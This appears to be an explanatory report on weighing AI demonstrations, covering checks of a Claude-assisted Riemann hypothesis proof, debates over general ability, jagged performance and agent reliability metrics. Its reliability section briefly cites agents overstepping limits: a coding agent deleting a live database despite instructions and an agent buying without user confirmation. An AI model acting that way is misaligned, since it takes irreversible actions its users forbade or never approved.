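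Volunteers started work at once. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics) jointly declared their "full confidence" in the proof. The table draws on accounts by Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Mint (2026).

| What could have been wrong | How the volunteers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A step does not follow | Ran Lean's own checker and four separately written kernels | All accepted the proof |
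| The author assumed something he should have proved | Listed the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The author left a gap | Searched for "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step in Lean | None |
| Someone altered the library | Compared its files with the official ones | Identical |
| Hidden code deceives the checker | Rebuilt the proof in isolation and checked an inert copy | The same proof |
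| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Compared it with Mathlib's statement, using two tools | A match |

Several kernels are better than one because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the kernels used here also have formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

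A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but it cannot detect whether that statement is the famous conjecture. The comparison of statements addresses this problem. For example, someone could define a trivial function, call it "zeta" and prove a valid theorem about it. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a person still has to judge whether the statement is the right one.

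Readers found problems in the code behind two earlier claims. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a verified Lean formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Another user replied by quoting a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. A month earlier, Logan (2025) had reported that the code for a different Riemann project built successfully, but a reader found that a faulty settings file made the build command do nothing.

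Alpöge's theorem uses a definition that he did not write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before the proof. The volunteers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and they read the underlying definitions to make sure they matched the standard mathematical ones. He also proved a generalized version, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

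Some of the longest checks were still running on 22 November, and at least one leading expert, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, was waiting for them. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since repeated the checks on the original code and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions they had written with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and the other about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day and again found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

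The proof could now be wrong only if several independently written checkers shared an undetected flaw or everyone who read the definitions misread them, and neither is likely.

Official recognition will take much longer. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, in early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and no journal had published a full, readable account. The institute's present rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before December 2028. Rubinstein has drafted an explanation of the main ideas, but the 265-page version of 22 November still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Mathematicians therefore have very strong reasons to believe the theorem but only partly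 understand why it is true.

### What remains unknown about how it was found

The checkers examined the finished proof but could not examine the six weeks of work that produced it. The main source on that work is Alpöge's own note.

He says he played a substantial role, first having the two of them combine two ideas from a simpler problem, then guiding Claude to the right setting for the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument is modeled on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in an easier part of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and the new proof replaces it with a long chain of transformations.

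It is unclear whose idea the chain was. Hindustan Times understood the note to mean that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be, while Maier thought it credited Claude with the chain itself. The passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* credits Claude with the length but says earlier ideas "led us" to examine such chains, which fits either reading. Alpöge also warned that his description of Claude's parts of the argument came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

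In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the number theorist and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". If he is right, the proof shows what Claude can do when an expert number theorist directs it. How far Claude would have got with a weaker mathematician, or alone, is unknown.

Earlier work by another company may also have helped. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced that its model had solved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls the step from that result to the full proof a "very big leap forward".

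There also seems to be no public figure for what this proof cost. Globes' *Who will get the prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician or the AI?* relays a BBC report that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for attempts at problems like this one, but that estimate covers their efforts in general.

No one has said how many approaches failed, either. Anthropic disclosed much more about an earlier attempt, described in Yeniçağ's *AI lends a hand with one of mathematics' 150-year-old locks*. An employee told an unreleased model to really try to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it worked alone for about a day and a half. It divided the work among 60 sub-agents, tested 650 ideas and wrote 31 million tokens, the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use. It failed to prove the hypothesis but found new limits on where the zeros can lie.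 At the price OpenAI charges for Astra's output, $50 per million tokens, the text would cost about $1,550. If the successful search really cost millions, it was a far larger effort.

One valid proof is enough to establish the theorem, however many attempts failed. But the failed attempts matter for predicting how Claude will do on the next hard problem, as do any problems that Anthropic may have tried and abandoned without announcing it.

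Selective choice of task is less of a worry here than with most demonstrations, because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a test of very advanced AI. Zvi observes that sceptics could explain earlier successes by saying that AI companies were picking famous problems that happened to suit AI. The company also had few comparable problems to choose from. Only five of the seven Clay problems remained, excluding the Poincaré conjecture, which a mathematician solved years ago, and Navier–Stokes, for which OpenAI had claimed a solution. Even with a 10% chance at each of the five, a company would have had only a 41% chance of solving any. Forecasters had put the odds much lower. According to Understanding AI, a group with strong track records gave a 10% chance that any further Clay problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

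In the announcement, Alpöge also wrote that a full written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. Three days later he said the figure was a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported, but The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave it in December. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could check the proof, but nobody outside Anthropic had been able to check the page count.

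### What a viewer should ask for

These are ranked by how much the answer is likely to change a viewer's mind on the day of the demonstration:

1. **The number of attempts.** Ask how many times the presenter tried, including rehearsals, and what happened in the rest. Without an answer, a success shows only that the system can do the task. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts leave room for doubt, because a system that fails 14% of the time will manage such a run about once in 20 tries.
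2. **The choice of task.** Ask who chose it, and when. A task that an outsider picks on the spot is best, followed by one that the presenter announced before trying it. In a live demonstration, someone in the audience can ask for a small change, such as a different city or an extra passenger.
3. **The human input.** This includes hints, corrections and remote control, as well as the work of choosing the best of several outputs. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt set a good example in a paper based partly on a proof by GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how he labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. That takes time, and few companies will do it for a promotional video, but they could publish the prompts.
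4. **The cost.** Ask for the cost per success, with the failures included. If an attempt costs $20 and one in ten works, each success costs $200, before anyone is paid to find the one that worked.
5. **Outside replication.** This is the strongest evidence, and it comes last only because it is rarely available on the day. Ask whether outsiders can repeat the whole process or only check the result. Mathematicians can rerun every check on the Riemann proof, but they can't repeat the search, because Anthropic has not released the version of Claude that Alpöge used.

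## Inferring general ability from impressive performance

An honest, well-documented success establishes what one system did on one task. To get from there to general ability, people usually compare the system with a person:

1. The system did X.
2. A person who could do X could also do most other things.
3. So the system can do most other things.

Impressive performance implies general ability only if abilities occur together in machines as they do in people. Listeners rarely notice this assumption because it works so well with people.

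### Why it works for people

Brooks (2017), a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory, gives everyday examples. A tourist who gets sensible directions from a stranger will also ask him how to pay for the bus. Someone who can drive a manual car can almost certainly drive an automatic. A customer who asks a hardware store employee for an electrical fitting and is sent to the garden tools won't ask him where the bathroom fixtures are.

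These guesses succeed partly because human abilities correlate. For more than a century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People also have similar learning histories. A number theorist learned to talk, cross a road and notice when a friend is annoyed long before she learned any number theory, so her doctorate is good evidence that she can do all three.

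### Why it can fail for machines

Machines can learn a skill very differently from people. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. A model's training data may include thousands of sample answers to law exams but almost nothing about what nervous clients fail to tell their lawyers.

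Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, distinguishes performance, what a system visibly does, from competence, the wider ability that a person who did the same thing would have. In chess, for example, programs on ordinary laptops played better than any human ever had, but they couldn't explain in general terms why a move was good, or teach a beginner except by playing against her.

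Brooks's 2017 example was software that labels photographs. If a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume she also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The labelling systems of the time could only label more photos. Current chatbots can easily answer these Frisbee questions, so the example has dated. But that ability came later, from systems built differently, and nobody could have inferred it from the quality of the labels.

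Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to difficulty for machines. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when AI laboratories connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had two computers that played grandmaster-level chess if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable. Researchers now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

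Moravec's explanation is that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do these things superbly. We overlook the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't very good at it. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. He also expected hardware to catch up within fifty years, so he was claiming that machines would acquire some abilities later than others, not that any were out of reach.

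The prediction has held up better for robots than for common sense. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. But language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text alone.

The words people use for machines can hide these differences. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed it understood. In a passage that Desystemize reproduces, he advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Brooks similarly criticizes what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "learn", which have many meanings. A person who has learned a game can cope with a small change in the rules, but Brooks says AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, could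 not.

McDermott's exercise also works on current claims. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, an executive at the legal AI company Harvey said the model approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", Live Science reported. In McDermott's style, the model would be called G0034 and described as flagging unsupported assumptions in documents and suggesting wording. A law firm might pay well for that, but nobody would infer from the second description that G0034 could also calm a client or read a judge's mood.

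People also mistake limited early success for proof that a whole project will succeed. In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy and saw that optimism about AI rested on it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, took up the idea, writing that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. Moravec was far more hopeful about AI but saw the same pattern in the robotics of the 1980s, when one fashionable method after another produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

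Dreyfus drew too strong a conclusion from this when he said there was no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. The fallacy means only that an early success doesn't guarantee a later one. A long run of further successes, on problems that nobody had in mind at the start, is some evidence that the approach can go a long way.

### The "Sparks" paper

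The best-known attempt to infer general ability from impressive performance is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. They described experiments with an early version of GPT-4 and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI. Bubeck later moved to OpenAI, where he was involved in the mistaken Erdős announcement.

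"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on unusual tasks in fields from mathematics and programming to medicine and law. The researchers made up these tasks because they had to assume that GPT-4 might have seen any existing benchmark during training. They judged the answers themselves and acknowledged that this approach was subjective and informal.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes a task in which researchers asked GPT-4 how to arrange a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested placing the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, laying the laptop on top of them, then adding the bottle and the nail. In another task, the researchers asked GPT-4, which was trained on text, to draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram. The drawing was crude but recognizable. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4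 to restore it, the model placed the horn on the head. They repeated the drawing request over about a month while OpenAI was still developing the model, and the drawings improved.

Tasks like these are harder to complete from memory than exam questions, and success across so many fields is better evidence of generality than excellence in one. The paper also reported that GPT-4 often got short calculations wrong when it had to answer at once, though it did better when it wrote out the steps. It struggled to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, which requires planning the ending before starting. Bubeck and colleagues listed long-term memory, continual learning and knowing how confident to be among the abilities GPT-4 still needed.

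The objections to the paper are serious:

- **Training data.** An unusual request can have a familiar core. One of the opening examples was a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is in countless textbooks, so GPT-4 may only have had to turn it into verse.
- **Access.** Outsiders couldn't use the early version that the researchers had tested, so nobody could repeat the experiments on the same model.
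- **Grading.** Readers disagreed about a proof that the paper called correct. One thought a key step was nonsense, until others supplied the missing algebra and he settled on "incomplete".
- **Interests.** The researchers worked for Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, and many of the examples seemed chosen to impress.

Later models have supported part of the paper's conclusion. If "early version" meant that successors of the same general kind would go much further, the paper was right, at least in mathematics. Its list of missing abilities was also good, but developers have made uneven progress on them. Models now plan far better than GPT-4 did, largely because they write out long chains of reasoning before answering. But in July 2026 Margondai and colleagues still counted continual learning among the abilities deployed models lack. Astra's hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's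 tests was also still very high at 51%, though much lower than its predecessor's 92%.

According to Ireson-Paine, McDermott joked in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* about a researcher who treats identifying the flaws in version one of a program as equivalent to fixing them.

### Musk and LeCun on the Riemann proof

In November 2026, the Riemann proof set off the same argument on a larger scale, after volunteers had verified it within about a day. On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. As El Cronista noted, he gave no evidence in the post, which was a reply to a joke about the zeros of a function affecting an AI company's value.

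Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, supplied the missing argument in a long post, which Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* summarized. He ranks problems by how much raw intelligence they need. He argues that when an AI model excelled at AIME, an American mathematics competition, in late 2024, AI already had more raw intelligence than everyday engineering and business require. Now that it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, he argues, it has more than nearly every major field requires. He says models in other fields still needed specialized knowledge, context and know-how, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

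This is step two in its strongest form, and it depends on a single scale of difficulty that applies to people and machines alike. Moravec's paradox is a good reason to doubt that such a scale exists. Wang's own comparison also weakens his argument. He called the discovery of the atomic bomb a "homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, but even if the physics was that easy, building the bomb took years of industrial work by many thousands of people. Context and know-how make up a large part of many jobs, so a system without them can't yet do those jobs, however intelligent it is.

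Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied sarcastically to Musk that he had just learned we have superintelligence (NDTV, 2026). He called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving, which means driving anywhere, in any conditions, without human help. Most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, he wrote, while companies like Musk's have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

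The most interesting remark is about training data. If driving remains unsolved after billions of hours of recordings, lack of data can't be the whole explanation for Moravec's paradox. It is a common explanation today because the internet is full of text but has few records of physical skill.

Some of the replies NDTV collected were good too. One user pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, since she has spent her life learning how objects and people move. Another said that self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers and that the label "level 5" was irrelevant. LeCun's standard is strict, because many human drivers would fail a test that included every road in all weather.

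However, the best reply to LeCun is that driving is the wrong test for some definitions of AGI. Neither the definition by Morris and colleagues nor the one in OpenAI's charter requires a system to drive. A system that could do all of science and law from a desk would change the world even if it couldn't drive. Mastering driving would also be weak evidence that a system could do mathematics.

The best reply to Musk is that his evidence came from one field, where an expert had guided the model and software could check every step. The proof is superhuman in the sense that nobody had managed it in 167 years, but chess programs are superhuman in one field too. Claude is plainly broader, since it also writes code and answers questions about almost anything, but the proof doesn't show how well it does those things.

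Both men also moved between different systems in their arguments. The model that worked on the proof is not the software that drives cars. Bender (2026) argues that using the single term "AI" for programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate makes these separate, purpose-built systems look like one thing that learns flexibly. Her point applies less to language models, since a single one can translate, program and summarize. It applies fully to anyone who credits the combined best results of several systems to "AI", or who judges a theorem prover by a robot's failures.

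Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a narrower conclusion than Musk. In a post that Zvi quotes, he said the methods behind the proof should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which he feared included improving AI. Ability should then carry over to fields where a system gets immediate, reliable feedback on each attempt, because it can make millions of attempts and learn from them. That would cover much of programming, but not negotiating a merger, where the outcome may take five years to judge and remain disputed. Yudkowsky's claim is still a prediction, because Anthropic has not shown how the same methods do outside mathematics. Parts of AI research, such as choosing which questions to study, also have no definite test.

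### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

In a third reply, a user said LeCun reminded him of himself in 2024, when he mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The joke reflects an old complaint that sceptics name something machines can't do, and when a machine does it, they say it never required intelligence and name something else.

Plenty of evidence supports the complaint. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which is no longer true. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed unfamiliar problems among areas where people keep a real advantage, citing scores on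 the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Two months later, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did on the games of its successor, ARC-AGI-3.

Sceptics answer that a benchmark is only a proxy for general ability. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, because a person seems to. Chess programs then showed that searching through millions of positions was enough. People who changed their minds after that had learned something about chess, and it would have been odd to insist that the programs must be intelligent because people had once thought chess required it.

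Both sides have a point, and timing helps to show whether a revision is honest or an excuse. The ARC Prize Foundation warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", as its president, Greg Kamradt, recalled after Astra's result. The foundation's reason is that its puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect, while the real world is open-ended. This objection would have been much less convincing if the foundation had first raised it in September. Kamradt still called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization.

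People who named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI can fairly hold sceptics to it if the sceptics agreed. But a warning sign of powerful AI is different from a test of general ability, and treating the hypothesis as such a test now would move the goalposts in the other direction.

### How uneven current systems are

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Such correlations are evidence of a general ability in people, but they are weaker evidence in models, because the usual comparison mixes old, small models with new, large ones, and developers have been improving almost everything at once. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor is more informative. If a single ability drives all the scores,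 they should mostly rise together.

Astra's gains on specialized tests did not carry over to other tests. According to Live Science, OpenAI's figures put Astra 10% to 20% ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across specialized tests. But the two models were level on Artificial Analysis's composite index, and Astra did worse than Sol in tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra also fell in the rankings on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of OpenAI's test of professional tasks.

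A single composite index shouldn't be given too much weight. Live Science reported that Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two models tied for the lead after Artificial Analysis revised it on 7 September. Some of the declines may also be noise, or side effects of making Astra use fewer tokens, and OpenAI has since replaced that version. Still, a model can improve dramatically at unfamiliar puzzles and get worse at answering customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that success at the puzzles measures general ability.

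This unevenness is usually called jaggedness, from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The paper offers a mathematical explanation of why such gaps can persist even after large improvements in AI.

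All possible tasks can be pictured as lying along a line, with scattered points where the model has the right answer. Between these points it has to interpolate, and its expected error is greatest in the middle of a wide gap. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge, whose planks sag more where the pylons are farther apart.

Suppose the spans between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of her time on the short spans and 80% on the long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and her average falls to 3.4 metres, but she still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones.

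In the full model, the known points fall at random with density λ. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. A larger AI model has a higher λ, which shrinks both averages, but the second is still twice the first. Users of a much better AI model therefore encounter smaller errors on average, but the errors are just as unevenly distributed, and users can't see where the wide gaps are.

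The constant ratio follows from Gans's assumption that new knowledge is added at random points. Developers could even out the gaps by training on known weaknesses, so jaggedness may shrink faster than his model implies. In the meantime, a presenter who knows where a system is strong can choose tasks close to those strengths.

### Demonstrations that would show general ability

The most informative demonstrations use tasks that the system has not seen, that someone other than the developer chose, and that come from unrelated fields. The last condition matters more than people tend to think. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system either can or can't handle a whole field. A broad system can handle 90% of fields and a patchy one 50%. An outsider sets five tasks:

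| Tasks | Broad system passes all five | Patchy system passes all five | How much likelier for the broad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one randomly chosen field | 90% | 50% | 1.8 times |
| One from each of five randomly chosen fields | 59% | 3% | 19 times |
| All from a field the developer chose | 100% | 100% | No difference |

Ability varies within fields, so extra tasks from one field are somewhat informative. But we would still learn far less about a system's generality by testing it on ten more theorems than by testing it on a theorem, a tenancy dispute, a week's menu for a hospital ward and a faulty spreadsheet. At least some of the tasks should come from fields without an automatic checker, since on Yudkowsky's argument we should expect success wherever there is one.

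An examiner can catch memorized answers with little effort by making small changes to a problem. A reader of the Sparks paper suggested giving a model pairs of similar statements, one true and one made false by a small change, and asking it to prove each statement or find a counterexample. A system that has only memorized the proof will tend to "prove" both. With a game, the examiner could change a rule, as Brooks's remark about AlphaGo suggests.

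The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad met two of the conditions because the problems were new and the organizers chose them. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 within the human contestants' time limit. Margondai and colleagues rightly trust this result more than results that companies grade themselves, but it covers only mathematics.

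The Riemann proof has the same strengths and limit. No proof existed for Claude to copy, and the problem was famous long before Anthropic existed. To learn about general ability, outsiders would have to test the same version of Claude, with the same harness, on tasks from fields that Anthropic didn't choose, and publish every result.

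## Reliability and the failures a service can bear

A travel agent program that can book any trip may still sometimes book the wrong one. Before selling it, a company has to know how often that happens, whether anyone will notice in time, and what each mistake costs. An average success rate measures only how often mistakes happen. All three questions belong to step three of the five-step argument, which moves from ability to reliability.

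### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run a system several times on the same task report the results in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is also the probability that a presenter who records k takes of a demonstration gets at least one success. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p.

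| Success rate per attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 8% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% | 82% |

A high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is enough for the presenter. But a manager who has an agent send out the same sales report every week, and doesn't read it first, needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each report has a 90% chance of being right, she has about a one in eight chance of getting through 20 weeks without a bad one.

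When attempts aren't independent, agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts on a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. The second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt, so its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%. A company can learn which 40 tasks not to give the first agent, but with the second it can only try again, which helps if somebody can tell that an attempt has failed.

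### Errors over a long task

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 49% chance (0.99^70) of completing 70 steps without an error. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.986% of its steps right.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the agent catches and fixes nine out of ten of its own errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of success rises to 93%. A programming agent can often do this, because it can run the program, see that it crashes and correct the line, but an agent that emails a contract to the wrong client can't undo the mistake.

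Errors also tend to cluster. At a 1% error rate per step, a 70-step run has 0.7 errors on average. If all the errors occurred in runs where the agent had misread the request, with seven in each, only one run in ten would fail, and the success rate would be 90% with the same number of errors. The 49% figure is therefore a useful caution about long tasks without feedback, but a poor estimate for work where mistakes show up in time to be fixed.

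### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n. For the company to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below f, such a run must have had at most a 5% chance of happening by luck:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is close to 3/f for small f.

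To support a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a company needs 299 trials without a failure. It needs about 3,000 for 99.9% and about 30,000 for 99.99%. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,700 in total to support the 99.9% claim.

The trials also have to resemble the work that customers will bring, including the dogs and mismatched passports. Strictly speaking, the count restarts when the model changes, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship within about three months. Checking 3,000 trials by hand at $15 each costs $45,000, which a large company can easily afford. Testing for 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 trials, which would cost about $4.5 million to check.

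Even a hundred live demonstrations can't come close to this, and neither can most benchmarks, which contain a few hundred tasks at most.

### Time horizons at different success rates

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR usually leads with the 50% figure, but few customers would accept that failure rate from an accountant preparing tax returns.

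The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to convert one success rate into another in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = e^(−λt),

where λ is the constant failure rate. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate: T(p) = −ln p / λ. Dividing this by the formula for 50% removes λ:

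T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5.

A single measured horizon therefore predicts all the others. METR's original set of tasks gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts these:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| 90% | 15% | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 1.45% | 4 minutes |
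| 99.9% | 0.14% | 25 seconds |

METR also measured Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about 9% of its 50% horizon and less than a third of the prediction. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came closer to the formula, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month as Opus 4.5, had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes, so a buyer who ranked the two by 50% horizon would have picked the one that did worse at 80%.

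The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a machine, as the jaggedness of current systems would suggest. Suppose that 16% of tasks at every length are beyond the agent, and that the rest follow Ord's model. Success is then 0.84 × e^(−λt), and the 80% horizon falls to 9.4% of the 50% horizon, almost exactly what METR found. This can't be quite right, because it would cap success at 84% on even the shortest tasks, and good models complete nearly all tasks that take a person a minute. But it shows that a fairly small share of impossible tasks is enough to make the formula inaccurate. METR noted that Opus 4.5 did relatively well on the longer tasks, which would also happen if the agent corrected its errors as it worked.

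Measurement error may account for some of the gap. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty, and at the bottom of that range 27 minutes would be about 25% of the 50% horizon, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer data haven't settled the matter. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By May, the strongest models had become too capable for that set too, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. For the newest models, the ratio between the two horizons therefore depends partly on a 50% horizon that nobody can measure well.

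METR instead fits a logistic curve to its data. The logistic curve that fits the two original figures for Opus 4.5, when extended to 99% success, gives a horizon of about seven seconds, compared with four minutes in Ord's model. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because both lie far outside the range in which METR had useful data, so a company that needs 99% success has to test at that level.

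### Measuring reliability directly

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from ability. It starts from agents that seemed capable and then failed in use. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking the user to confirm, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

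Rabanser and colleagues draw four dimensions of reliability from the practice of aviation, nuclear power and car-making, industries that had to work out long ago what makes a machine dependable. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time? | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
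| Robustness: does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability: does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety: how much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks in which it breaks no rule; severity when it does break one |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that it reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The Brier score combines both, using the squared gap between stated confidence and the result.

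Outcome consistency for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity.

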